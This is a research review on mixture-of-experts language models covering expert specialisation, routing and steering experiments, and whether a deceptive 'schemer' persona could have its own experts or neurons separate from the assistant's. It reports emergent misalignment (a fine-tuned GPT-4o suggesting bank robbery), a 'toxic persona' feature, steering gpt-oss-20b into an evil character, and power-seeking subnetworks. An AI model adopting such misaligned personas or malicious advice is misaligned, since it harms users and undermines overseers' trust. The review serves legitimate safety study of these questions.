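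Some of the labels are very specific. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in formulas written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another responds to patents and legal citations. One in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. An OLMoE expert in layer 14 completes abbreviations from role-playing games, such as DR for "damage reduction", but even this expert handles the games' rules rather than their characters' voices.

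To test whether the labels describe what experts contribute, the team used the labels alone to write 20 new sentences for each of 30 OLMoE experts. For an expert that completes stock phrases, a sentence might contain "the elephant in the room", where the expert should run on "the" and promote "room". In most cases the expert ranked first, or at least in the top eight, among the experts in its layer that promoted the right word. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the expert ran. The comparison with sentences written for other experts is more convincing, because the router did not choose the expert in 80 per cent of those cases.

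A label that fits an expert's largest outputs may not fit its other outputs. In *RouterInterp*, whose current version dates from October, Lasy and colleagues argue that most experts serve many small, largely unconnected topics. They start by noting that text contains far more small topics than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several, which could be related or unrelated.

Lasy and colleagues expect an expert to serve unrelated topics, because related topics would interfere with each other. An expert has a limited number of neurons, so if it serves two topics, some neurons will have to work for both. When both topics are present in the same hidden state, the expert performs two computations with the same neurons, and each adds noise to the other. Diseases and medical procedures often come up together, so an expert that served both would often have this problem. Preprocessor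 commands in the programming language C rarely come up together with herbs and spices, so one expert can serve both with little noise. Lasy and colleagues found an expert with that pair of topics, and another that combines medical conditions with electronic components. They add that load balancing over small batches also encourages experts to combine unrelated topics.

To measure how unrelated an expert's topics are, they took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert served one coherent domain, all 20 features should fall into one group. If the features had nothing to do with each other, the expected number of groups would be

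50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The average was 11.3 groups in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Experts were therefore more coherent than chance but far from limited to a single domain.

Both reference points are uncertain. A domain as broad as medicine could easily spread over several of the 50 groups, so a domain expert might score 3 or 4 instead of 1. The chance figure assumes groups of equal size. With unequal groups it would be lower, which would put real experts closer to chance. The researchers also assigned each feature to only one expert, which may have split up related features. The evidence still goes against the idea that a typical expert serves one subject, but these problems make the exact degree of disorder uncertain.

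Lasy and colleagues also tested the two ways of describing experts against each other. They used passages of which 15 per cent activated the expert in question, close to the rate at which experts really run:

| Source of the description | F1 on gpt-oss-20b | F1 on OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the tokens that most often reach the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages with the largest outputs, as in Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
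| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Much of the drop from 0.8 comes from the harder test. Always answering "yes" scores 0.67 when half of the passages activate the expert, but only 0.26 when 15 per cent do. Herbst and colleagues also drew their test passages from the expert's strongest activations, where a narrow label fits best. On OLMoE, 19 per cent of the descriptions their method produced were so narrow that they scored zero on ordinary passages. An expert may do a nameable job where its output is largest and many other things elsewhere, so both findings can be true of the same expert. Even the best descriptions left much of the routing unexplained.

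Experts that respond to one language seem to be a counterexample. Lasy and colleagues reply that an expert that often runs on Spanish still has many other roles, and that Spanish would be a small part of its work over a wider range of text. This is plausible as a claim about how often the expert runs. But when Chen and colleagues blocked such experts, performance on mathematics in other languages barely dropped, so the experts' other roles mattered little for that ability.

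The interference argument predicts that characters will share experts. A token normally has one speaker, so the assistant and the schemer rarely appear in the same hidden state, and one expert could serve both with little interference. However, that expert might use different neurons for each, so two characters with the same expert path could still have separate machinery. A record of expert selections would not reveal this separation.

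### Domains inside mixed experts

In November, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked inside the experts. They gave every neuron a score for how much it contributes on a given body of text:

I = ‖w‖ · √( Σₜ (gₜaₜ)² )

For each token t, aₜ is the neuron's activity and gₜ is the router's weight for the neuron's expert, which is zero if the router did not choose it. The vector w is what the neuron adds to the expert's output per unit of activity. If the expert runs on two tokens with weights of 0.4 and 0.25, and the neuron's activity is 3 on the first and 2 on the second, the products gₜaₜ are 1.2 and 0.5. The square root of the sum of their squares is 1.3, so if w has a length of 2, the score is 2.6. A neuron can score highly because it is very active, because its expert runs often, or because its output vector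 is long.

The team computed these scores in six models for nine groups of text. Eight covered chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as free text and as multiple-choice questions, and the ninth was code. They split each group into two halves of 64 documents and, for each half, picked out the highest-scoring 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer (6,144 of 98,304 in Qwen3-30B-A3B). The two halves of a group shared 58 to 74 per cent of their top neurons, depending on the model. Two different groups shared 15 to 24 per cent, well above the 6.25 per cent expected by chance.

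Vocabulary could explain this, as it could explain much of OLMoE's specialisation by domain. The team therefore repeated the comparison using only the tokens that occur in all the groups, in both halves. Only 6 to 11 different tokens met this condition, but they are common enough to fill 9 to 16 per cent of all positions. Some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Same group, all tokens | Different groups, all tokens | Same group, common tokens | Different groups, common tokens |
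|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66 | 16 | 72 | 29 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70 | 19 | 75 | 33 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 58 | 15 | 74 | 36 |
| OLMoE | 74 | 24 | 86 | 48 |

Different groups of text shared more neurons when the tokens were the same, so vocabulary explains part of the original gap, but 74 to 91 per cent of it remained across the six models. The same token depends on different neurons in a medical text than in a mathematical one. This is the strongest evidence so far that context, as well as the word itself, determines which feed-forward parameters matter. A similar test for personas would have two characters say the same words.

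Differences in neurons can reflect the format of a text rather than the knowledge it requires. Free-text and multiple-choice versions of the same subject area shared 35 per cent of their top neurons on average, compared with 61 to 67 per cent for two samples in the same format. Medical knowledge presumably doesn't change when a question comes with four options, so many of these neurons must respond to the form of the text. The assistant and the schemer could likewise have separate neurons for how they speak and the same ones for what they know.

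The neurons for one kind of text cluster in certain experts, but those experts are also selected almost as often as average on other text. Zhou and colleagues took the top neurons that belonged to only one group of text, such as medicine, and looked for experts with more than their share of them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 16 per cent of experts were enriched in this way for a typical group, and they held 83 per cent of the neurons exclusive to it. They received 40 per cent of the expert selections on that group's text and 14 per cent on the other groups' text, where an even spread would have given them 16 per cent. In all six models, enriched experts received a larger share of selections on their own group's text than on the others', by 4 to 26 percentage points.

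Two groups of text that use the same expert also tend to rely on different neurons within it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, two groups shared 16 per cent of their top neurons. They would have shared 29 per cent if each expert had supplied the same number of top neurons as it actually did, but its neurons had kept the same order of importance for every text. This fits the interference argument, in which one expert performs different computations for different topics. It also explains how Jiang and colleagues could find almost no difference between subjects in how often Mixtral used each expert, while other researchers found specialisation.

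To test whether the models depend on these neurons, the team switched off the top 10 per cent for one group of text at a time. With the code neurons switched off, all six models scored zero on one programming test and at most 0.4 per cent on another. With either set of mathematics neurons switched off, none scored above 1.1 per cent on a test of school mathematics. Switching off a random 10 per cent lowered scores by at most 16 points on any test. But the team tested each altered model only on tasks that matched the neurons they had switched off, and those included neurons that the models also rely on for other kinds of text. Programming clearly depends on the code neurons, but other abilities may too, so the experiment does not show that code has separate machinery.

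### What changes when the assistant takes shape

Zhou and colleagues used the same score to measure how much later training rearranges a model. They ranked the neurons in each layer by importance at successive saved versions of a model and computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means that no neuron changed rank. They followed OLMoE throughout its training, then checked the result by combining the initial training of OpenMoE with the later training of Instella, another open model.

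During initial training, the median correlation between one saved version and the next was 0.939 for OLMoE and 0.842 for OpenMoE. Between the first and last versions, the correlation was only 0.34 for OLMoE and 0.45 for OpenMoE. Neurons often changed rank even when hardly any routing shifted between experts. In OLMoE, the division of labour inside experts kept changing after its router settled early in training.

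In later training, the medians were 0.997 for OLMoE and 0.9975 for Instella. These figures, like the stable overall use of OLMoE's experts, suggest that developers build the assistant mostly from existing machinery.

The medians hide the most relevant step, however. Each combines three stages, and nearly all the change happened in one of them, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers:

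| Stage of later training | OLMoE | Instella |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.972 | 0.853 |
| Training on preferences | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Final stage | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Supervised fine-tuning is the stage where a model first learns to answer consistently as an assistant. It reordered Instella's neurons about as much as training typically reordered OpenMoE's between one saved version and the next. The comparison is rough because the intervals vary in length and the models differ, but "barely reorders" describes only the stages after fine-tuning.

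A small private set of neurons could exist even when the correlation is very high. If a random fraction of neurons moved to random places in the ranking and the rest stayed put, the correlation would fall by about that fraction. The experts in an OLMoE layer have 65,536 neurons in total, so a correlation of 0.997 is compatible with about 200 of them moving this way. The 0.972 for supervised fine-tuning is compatible with about 1,900, nearly as many as two experts contain. There is no evidence in the data that the changes were concentrated like this, but a rank correlation over a whole layer could not rule it out.

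The score also measures only the size of a neuron's contribution. Fine-tuning could change what a neuron does by changing the direction of w, without changing the neuron's importance. The team also ran every version on plain text, without the markers that show whose turn it is in a chat. If the assistant has neurons that become active mainly after those markers, this method would have underestimated their importance. A direct test would run the models before and after fine-tuning on both the assistant's turns and another character's, and compare the results.

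We can infer even less about the schemer from the stability of later training. According to Marks and colleagues, models learn to simulate characters during initial training, and that is when neurons change places most. If ordinary training gives a deceptive character any neurons of its own, it could do so long before developers begin to shape the assistant.

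## 2026: what changes when a token is sent to different experts

The experts that a model uses most for mathematics may not be the ones that do the mathematics, because the router may pick them for some other feature of mathematical text, such as digits. To find out what an expert contributes, researchers have to change which experts run and see how the output changes.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Ban&Pick*, tested the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B uses most often on mathematics. They removed one expert at a time and measured how far the model's predictions shifted on 1,000 maths questions. Most removals made almost no difference, but three had a larger effect, especially that of an expert in layer 9. The researchers then forced the router to include one of the experts on 24 problems that the model had got wrong. With the layer-9 expert, the model solved five of them. Adding experts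 whose removal had changed little also helped little. *What Gets Activated* (2026) distinguishes "domain experts", which the router tends to select for a particular subject, from "driver experts", which change how well the model performs on that subject when they are disturbed.

The choice of experts in a single layer may hardly matter. In *UniPool*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) replaced the router with random choice in one layer at a time, across the deeper half of three models. On average, Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy over five tests fell from 73.0 to 72.1 per cent, and the other two models lost 1.2 and 1.6 percentage points. The other layers routed normally, so routing as a whole could matter much more. But a difference in which experts two characters use in one late layer is, by itself, weak evidence that their abilities differ.

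### Three paths for a colon

Individual experts handle many unrelated topics. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, argue that the paths tokens take through experts across layers are much more specific. They followed 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and recorded the top-ranked expert in each layer. Some colons came before a data type in code ("a: int"), others introduced a list ("the following information: user ID"), and others separated hours from minutes ("09:30"). Colons in these three uses took visibly different paths.

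Ye and colleagues then searched ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text for tokens that took identical paths through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. One path grouped "overseas" with two Chinese words for the same idea. Another grouped "cholesterol" and "sugar" with the Spanish word for fat. They found thousands of such groups but don't report what share of tokens belong to one. With 32 experts per layer, there are 32⁹, or about 3.5 × 10¹³, possible paths through nine layers, so a path can be specific even if its individual experts are not.

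To explain the pattern, they split each hidden state into a part that the router can read and a part that it cannot:

h = h_vis + h_blind, where W h_blind = 0

The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to extract information from each part. Information about the text's language, the token's identity and its position in the text was mostly in the unreadable part, especially in the middle layers. Information about which character is speaking might be there too, but the researchers did not probe for it.

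A character represented in the part of the hidden state that the router can't read could still affect what the chosen experts compute, because they process the whole hidden state. Information can also move between the unreadable and readable parts from one layer to the next. A probe could predict the next layer's top-ranked expert about 65 to 75 per cent of the time from the unreadable part, compared with about 35 per cent from the readable part. A schemer could therefore use the same experts as the assistant in one layer and different ones in the next.

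### Forcing a token onto another path

Ye and colleagues recorded paths without changing them. Athmaram and colleagues forced tokens onto chosen paths to see whether this changed what the model wrote. To build a path for religion, they took a few tokens that clearly express the topic, such as "prayer", "scripture" and "faith", and noted each token's top-ranked expert in every layer. They made the most common of these experts in each layer that layer's target.

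While Qwen3-30B-A3B generated text, the researchers added 8 to the target expert's score, usually in layers 16 to 31. This multiplies the expert's weight relative to the others by e⁸, or about 3,000. The router still picked the other seven experts as usual. Any large change to routing might disturb the output, so they compared each target path with a random path, made by adding 8 to the score of one randomly drawn expert per layer.

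They first tried to change the output's format. They took colons that come before a data type in code, where the model would normally write something like "float", and steered the model onto the path for clock times. Digits went from 8.7% to 79.2% of the output's characters, compared with 1.8% on the random path. But the model produced strings such as "188108824081", so the path made it write digits rather than sensible times.

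Steering towards a topic, by contrast, made topic words more probable but hardly changed the text. The researchers built a religion path from Chinese tokens and applied it to 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the path could not work simply by repeating the words that defined it. The probability of English religion words rose to 7.1 times its value on the random path, and to 12.4 times for a second list of words that the researchers had set aside. A money path raised the probability of money words to 3.6 times the random-path value, but they still made up only about 1 per cent of the words written, no more than on the random path.

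Athmaram and colleagues suggest that formats persist because they reinforce themselves: once the model has written a digit, another digit becomes more likely. They tested this by steering only some of the 12 tokens in each continuation:

| Tokens steered | Digits as a share of the output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.085 |
| The first | 0.21 |
| The first four | 0.60 |
| All after the fourth | 0.41 |
| All | 0.79 |

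A push on the first four tokens was enough to start a run of digits, which supports the explanation for formats. The researchers did not test whether topic words fail to reinforce themselves. A simpler explanation may be that the topic paths had so little effect on the text because topic words remained improbable. Even after the sevenfold rise, religion words had a combined probability of only 0.83 per cent, or about one token in 120, while the format path raised the probability of clock-time tokens above 40 per cent.

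Both kinds of steering worked mainly in the middle layers. For clock times, steering there produced a probability of 0.418, compared with 0.076 in the early layers and 0.088 in the late ones. For religion, only the two middle blocks of eight layers had any effect. Many languages also share experts in the middle layers, so if a character's path worked the same way, it would affect more than the wording nearest the output.

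Of nine topics, only religion and money responded strongly to steering. Law responded weakly, while medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not respond reliably. Steering towards nature made religion words more likely and nature words less likely. Language could not be steered at all. Neither the rarity nor the distinctiveness of a topic's words explained the differences.

The method also gives the promoted expert much more weight than ordinary routing does. A top-ranked expert normally has a weight of about 0.42, and the added score raises this to about 0.96, leaving almost nothing for the other seven. When the researchers reduced the religion expert's weight to about 0.55, religion words were still 3.5 times as likely as without steering. The effect disappeared at 0.27. Promoting a random expert had no such effect at any weight they tried, so the choice of expert matters, but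 only if its weight is large.

Religion steering did not work on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the words were 0.2 times as likely as on the random path. Athmaram and colleagues suspect that the model's shared experts and fine-grained routing together leave no single expert that could carry a topic. Qwen1.5-MoE also has shared experts, but religion steering worked there, making the words 3.2 times as likely as on the random path, so shared experts alone cannot explain the failure. The models also differ in size and training data.

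Forcing a path shows what its experts can make the model do, but not what the model depends on them for. So Athmaram and colleagues also removed one target expert at a time when the router had chosen it naturally. This did not damage the topic more reliably than removing a comparable expert, perhaps because the rest of the model compensated. They did not remove whole paths, which would more directly test whether a capability belongs to a path.

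### Better experts that the router does not choose

If the choice of experts affects the output, the router may sometimes choose badly. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested this on correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to hard mathematics problems. At each token, they compared the router's choice in the last layer with 32 other sets of eight experts, drawn from the 32 experts with the highest scores. All the sets required the same amount of compute. For each set, the researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to the next token in the correct solution.

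They sorted the tokens by their average probability under the alternative sets. The results, in per cent:

| Average probability under the alternatives | Share of tokens | Probability with the router's choice | Probability with the best set | How often the router's choice was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 78.7 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 51.9 |
| 50 to 90 | 14.3 | 77.9 | 88.9 | 1.5 |
| 50 or below | 6.9 | 40.2 | 60.6 | 0.8 |

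For most tokens, the choice of experts made almost no difference. On the hardest 7 per cent, the best of the 33 sets of experts raised the probability of the right token by 20.4 percentage points. The router's choice was the best set only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a random pick. But it ranked in the top ten 37 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent by chance, so overall it was about average. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE, the gain on hard tokens was between 12 and 25 points.

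The gap exaggerates what a better router could achieve, because the researchers identified the best set of experts after seeing the next token, while a router must choose without seeing it. Some of those tokens may also have been lucky guesses that no router should favour.

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to how routers learn. Training adjusts each expert's score according to the effect of a small change on the prediction loss C. In the notation used earlier for an MoE layer, that effect is

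∂C/∂rⱼ = gⱼ · ∇C · (fⱼ(h) − y) if the router chose expert j, and 0 if it did not

Here ∇C is the direction in which moving the layer's output increases the loss. If a chosen expert's output fⱼ(h) points further in that direction than the combined output y, training lowers that expert's score. An unchosen expert produces no output, so the prediction loss contains no information about whether it would have done better. Load balancing can bring underused experts into use, but it depends on how often they run, not on whether they would have improved a particular prediction.

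To test whether the router could learn to make better choices, the team retrained only the last layer's router on about 2,300 correct solutions. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this router has 262,144 parameters, less than 0.001 per cent of the model. On hard tokens, they trained it to favour the best set of experts they had sampled over its current choice. They then counted how many recent competition problems each model solved at least once in K attempts. Both Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b did slightly better for most values of K, but the improvement clearly exceeded the statistical uncertainty for only some of them.

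It is less clear whether the improvement came from better choices on hard tokens. On solutions written by the original model, the new router chose the best set of experts for 1.9 per cent of these tokens, up from 0.6 per cent, but the tokens' average probability fell from 37.5 to 35.0 per cent. The comparison is rough because changing the router also changes which tokens count as hard.

In *Awakening Dormant Experts*, Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also improved factual answers by rerouting tokens. They suspected that routers favour experts for common patterns over experts that hold rare facts. They measured how much removing each expert hurt the prediction of difficult tokens routed to it, then added a small bonus to the router scores of the most important experts. They also activated fewer experts in layers that seemed to handle mostly syntax and more in layers that seemed to hold more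 knowledge, keeping the total the same. Across three models, average scores on tests of factual accuracy rose by 3.1 percentage points, but much of this gain came from DeepSeek-V2-Lite's results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. On TriviaQA, which is closer to plain recall of facts, the three models' scores changed by +1.2, −0.4 and +3.7 points.

The multilingual experiments by Bandarkar and colleagues are perhaps the clearest example of an ability that ordinary routing only partly uses. Their largest gain was in Swahili, where steering gpt-oss-20b towards its experts for English mathematics raised accuracy from 52.4 to 62.0 per cent. They changed no parameters, so the model could already solve the additional problems with the parameters it had. Steering layers just outside the middle ones made results worse, and even the best settings lowered accuracy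 in a few languages.

An MoE model can therefore have an ability in its parameters that it doesn't use, because the router doesn't select the experts that would help. In principle, the router could select experts under one persona that it doesn't select under another. But so far, rerouting has mostly improved existing abilities by a few percentage points. None of these experiments uncovered a skill that the model had seemed to lack altogether.

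### Experts small enough to read

In ordinary MoE models, it is hard to predict what changing an expert will do because each expert has many neurons. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, avoided this problem by training a model with very simple experts. Each expert responds to a single direction in the hidden state and adds a multiple of one other direction. The model has only 76 to 84 million parameters, depending on the version, with 1,024 experts in each of its eight layers. Its unusual router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and picks the experts whose directions are closest to the token's.

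Because each expert adds only one direction, the researchers could list the words it makes more likely. One expert promotes "before", "after" and "prior", and another promotes the names of European capitals. Although the experts are this simple, by the researchers' count only about 15 per cent have a single clear meaning, while 65 per cent are moderately mixed.

They then intervened on some of the clear cases. Steering tokens towards an expert for words about time raised the probability of such words by a median of 321 per cent over 44 prompts, including unrelated ones about recipes and chemistry. Blocking one expert for places lowered the probability of place words by 23 per cent, and rewriting a place expert's output lowered it by 46 per cent. Rewriting the output had no effect on unrelated prompts, which suggests that the expert's role was fairly specific.

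Blocking random experts had no effect either, but this is a weak control because each layer has so many experts that a random one would rarely have run anyway. Blocking the target experts for numbers and for linking words such as "Moreover" had almost no effect, also because those experts would rarely have run.

Steering towards two experts worked well only if they were in different layers. Steering towards the time expert alone raised the probability of time words by 567 per cent. Adding a number expert from another layer reduced the increase only slightly, to 513 per cent, but adding a place expert from the same layer reduced it to 41 per cent. Anyone building a character from several traits this way would have to use experts in different layers.

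Steering also worked in a version of the model with a standard router, so it does not depend on the special router. The simple experts may matter more, and the researchers do not claim that their results extend to large models with full-sized experts. Their companion paper, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), found that five different routing designs predicted text about equally well. An expert can therefore have a specific effect in a trained model even though a different routing design would have predicted text about as well.

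None of these studies steered a model towards a character. Athmaram and colleagues came closest by steering towards a path for emotion, but emotion is a topic rather than a character, and the steering had no reliable effect.

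## 2024 to 2026: whether experts or neurons divide up by character

Researchers could test directly whether characters have separate machinery by having an ordinary MoE model speak as two characters and comparing the experts or neurons each character depends on. The closest studies each do only part of this. Some use dense models, and others build the separate parts into the model. The one that links traits to experts in existing MoE models looks at the kind of answer a user wants, not the character giving it.

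### Separate adapters for each personality

Developers can give personalities separate parts by adding the parts themselves. Dan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *P-Tailor*, did this with adapters, which are small trainable matrices attached to a model whose own parameters stay fixed. Where the original model multiplies a hidden state h by a matrix W, the adapted model computes

Wh + c · Σⱼ ωⱼBⱼAⱼh

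Each pair of small matrices Bⱼ and Aⱼ is one adapter, ωⱼ is its weight, and c is a constant. The researchers attached 16 adapters to each of the large matrices in Llama-2-7B-chat, a dense model. They trained the adapters on dialogues written by GPT-3.5, about 1,000 for each of ten personalities. These were the high and low ends of the "Big Five" traits from psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

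The router in this system never sees the hidden state. It reads a label for the personality that the user has selected, so every token of a reply gets the same mix of adapters. Even with this label as its only input, the router gave different personalities similar weights. Dan and colleagues therefore added a penalty on similarity:

L = Σ ωᵢ · ωₖ, summed over all pairs of different personalities i and k

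Here ωᵢ is the list of adapter weights for personality i. If two personalities each split their weight evenly between two adapters, the product of their lists is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If one has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other has 0.1 and 0.9, the product falls to 0.18. With the penalty, the router gave each personality one main adapter and used the others as support.

To test the result, the researchers put a personality questionnaire to the model and had GPT-3.5 rate the answers from 1 to 5. A good system should score high when it plays the high end of a trait and low when it plays the low end, with a largest possible gap of 4:

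| Set-up | Average gap |
|---|---|
| One adapter for all personalities, with prompts to switch between them | 3.22 |
| A separate adapter for each personality | 3.28 |
| 16 adapters and a router, without the penalty | 3.55 |
| 16 adapters and a router, with the penalty | 3.72 |

Partial separation worked best here. Personalities with an adapter entirely to themselves came across less strongly than personalities that shared some of their adapters.

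Heo, Jin and Jo (2026), in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, used a similar design to simulate people who seek emotional support online, from the cooperative to the withdrawn. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit conversations, froze it, and added four adapters to each of its linear layers. A router sets the mix of adapters once per conversation from a numerical profile of the help-seeker, with traits such as resistance to advice and willingness to disclose. An extra training term pushes the router to use different mixes for seekers with different profiles. After training, one adapter had the most weight for withdrawn seekers and another for open, cooperative ones.

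The simulated seekers matched their profiles with an average F1 score of 0.549. The fine-tuned model scored 0.515 without adapters, so the shared model accounted for most of that score. Heo and colleagues did not switch off individual adapters, so the weights show which adapter was dominant for a type of seeker but not which behaviors depended on it.

These systems show that designers can make parts of a model specialise by personality, but both used a special training term to do it. Their training data also taught ways of talking, while knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or software stays in the frozen parameters, which every personality uses. An adapter could hold an ability of its own if it alone were trained on the relevant material, but neither team tried this.

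### The toxic persona as a direction

Ordinary training can also produce an internal representation of a character. The best-known example comes from research on emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on data such as incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, one of these models suggested robbing a bank.

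To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on hidden states from GPT-4o's middle layer. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's hidden state to find which features most strongly made it misbehave. They also subtracted the same directions from the fine-tuned models' hidden states to test whether they would stop misbehaving.

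The "toxic persona" feature, as the researchers named it, has the most control over misalignment. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other strong features relate to sarcasm. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations without increasing factual errors, while a satire feature did produce factual errors.

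This is good evidence that a model can represent a misaligned character and that this representation affects its behavior. But the toxic persona is a direction in the hidden state, which all the later layers take as input, not a module with its own abilities. Steering with it changes no parameters, so the original GPT-4o's parameters were already sufficient to produce the malicious answers.

The assistant has a similar feature. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, uses the same method to identify the features that weakened most after fine-tuning on bad advice. The top-ranked feature is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages. Adding it back to the misaligned models brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1 per cent, so fine-tuning had not removed what the models needed to behave as the assistant.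 Subtracting features of this kind from the original model, however, did little to misalign it.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes work by Christina Lu and colleagues, who extracted a direction in the model's hidden states for each of more than 275 characters, such as a teacher, a chef and a trickster. The characters differed most in how closely they resembled the default assistant. This suggests that the model places characters on common scales, but the method could not have revealed separate machinery, because it averages hidden states, and two averages will differ by some direction whether the same parameters or different ones produced them.

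### Persona directions in a model with experts

The OpenAI studies do not examine experts, and their method would work in the same way on a dense model. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered gpt-oss-20b, which is an MoE model. For each of 53 traits, they tried to compute

v = (average hidden state in answers that show the trait) − (average in answers that do not)

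They then added multiples of v to the hidden state while the model wrote. They couldn't compute v for "evil" this way, because the model refused to write any evil answers to average. Instead, they took the direction from a public version of gpt-oss-20b that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral. When asked to be evil, that version gave answers that scored 56 out of 100 for evil on average. When they added its direction to the original model, the score reached 62 at the best layer and strength.

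The original model had the parameters to play an evil character but would not do so on request, so this behaviour was hidden rather than absent, in the terms used earlier for capabilities. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers, however, because scores varied widely between answers, gpt-oss-20b itself was the judge, and Zeng and colleagues did not compare the direction with random ones of the same length.

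They also did not record which experts ran. A persona direction can affect routing in a simple way. If steering adds αv to the hidden state, the router's scores become

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

leaving aside the rescaling that real models apply to h first. Each expert's score shifts by a fixed amount. If the best unchosen expert is 0.2 behind the last chosen one, it will take that place once the shift favours it by more than 0.2. If the router cannot read v at all, then Wv = 0 and the layer's choice of experts stays the same. For an open model such as gpt-oss-20b, this takes one matrix multiplication per layer to check, but Zeng and colleagues do not report it.

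### Personality subnetworks

Directions describe what a model computes, so a character might still depend on particular weights. In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (February 2026), Ye, Wang and colleagues looked for such weights in three dense models: Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They deleted the weights that matter least for a persona and tested whether the remaining network expressed it.

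They first run the model on a small set of texts in the persona's voice, often about 100 examples, and record how active each input to a layer is. Every weight then gets a score:

Sᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼ| · Aⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to output i, and Aⱼ is the average size of input j on the persona's texts. A weight of 0.5 on an input with an average size of 0.2 scores 0.1. A weight of 0.1 on an input with an average size of 2 scores 0.2, so it is more likely to survive. For each output, the researchers keep the weights with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. The result is a mask, a list of which weights to keep. A second version of the method also takes into account how much each input varies. Neither version involves any training.

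The researchers made masks for the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types, which combine four either-or traits such as introvert or extravert. Psychologists do not regard Myers–Briggs as a validated test, but its types give the masks clear targets. With 60 per cent of the weights removed, the second version of the method produced the intended type 75 per cent of the time. The masks were also better than prompting at picking the line a fictional character would say. For scripts about Sherlock Holmes, for example, the masks were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for prompting.

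The results on power-seeking are more relevant to misaligned personas, but they are much weaker. The model had to choose between a power-seeking answer and its opposite, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Llama-2-13B scored 41 per cent with a prompt, 56.5 per cent with the best mask and 64 per cent after fine-tuning.

The paper gives two very different accounts of how much these subnetworks overlap. The masks for opposite types differed by an average of 0.75 to 1.34 per cent, depending on the trait, with slightly larger differences in the feed-forward layers than in attention. If these percentages are the share of weights on which two masks disagree, the introvert and the extravert use almost the same network.

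For power-seeking and wealth-seeking, Ye and colleagues instead divided the number of weights in both masks by the number in either. The result was 0.40 with the first version of the method and 0.24 with the second. Two random masks that each keep 40 per cent of the weights would score 0.16/0.64 = 0.25, so the second result could mean that the masks overlap no more than chance would predict. On the same scale, masks that disagree on 1.34 per cent of weights would score about 0.97. It would be odd for two similar kinds of ambition to share far fewer weights than introversion and extraversion do, and the paper does not explain the difference.

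A third version of the method makes masks for opposites, such as seeking and rejecting power, as different as possible. It chooses weights for the power-seeking mask, then excludes them from the power-rejecting mask. Because the method imposes this separation, it isn't evidence of how the model was organised.

The hidden states of the pruned models suggest that most of a mask's effect is common to all personas. In layer 25 of Llama-2-13B, the hidden states of the models pruned for two neighbouring types had a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Each had a similarity of 0.44 with the unpruned model. Removing the weights therefore changed the hidden states far more than the choice between these two personas did. The method failed to tell these two types apart, however, so other pairs may differ more.

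Ye and colleagues also measured general ability in Llama-3-8B, in per cent:

| Model | MMLU (exam questions) | HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 37.8 | 67.5 |
| Pruned, first version of the method | 36.9 | 66.8 |
| Pruned, second version | 36.2 | 65.3 |

They conclude that pruning does little harm, but guessing scores 25 per cent on MMLU, so the intact model was only 12.8 points above chance, and the second version lost an eighth of that margin. Lambert also warns that removing so many weights could damage fluency, recall or reasoning in ways that broad benchmarks miss. The table does not give scores for individual personas, so it cannot show whether one persona's mask keeps an ability that another's loses, as would happen if the ability belonged to the first persona.

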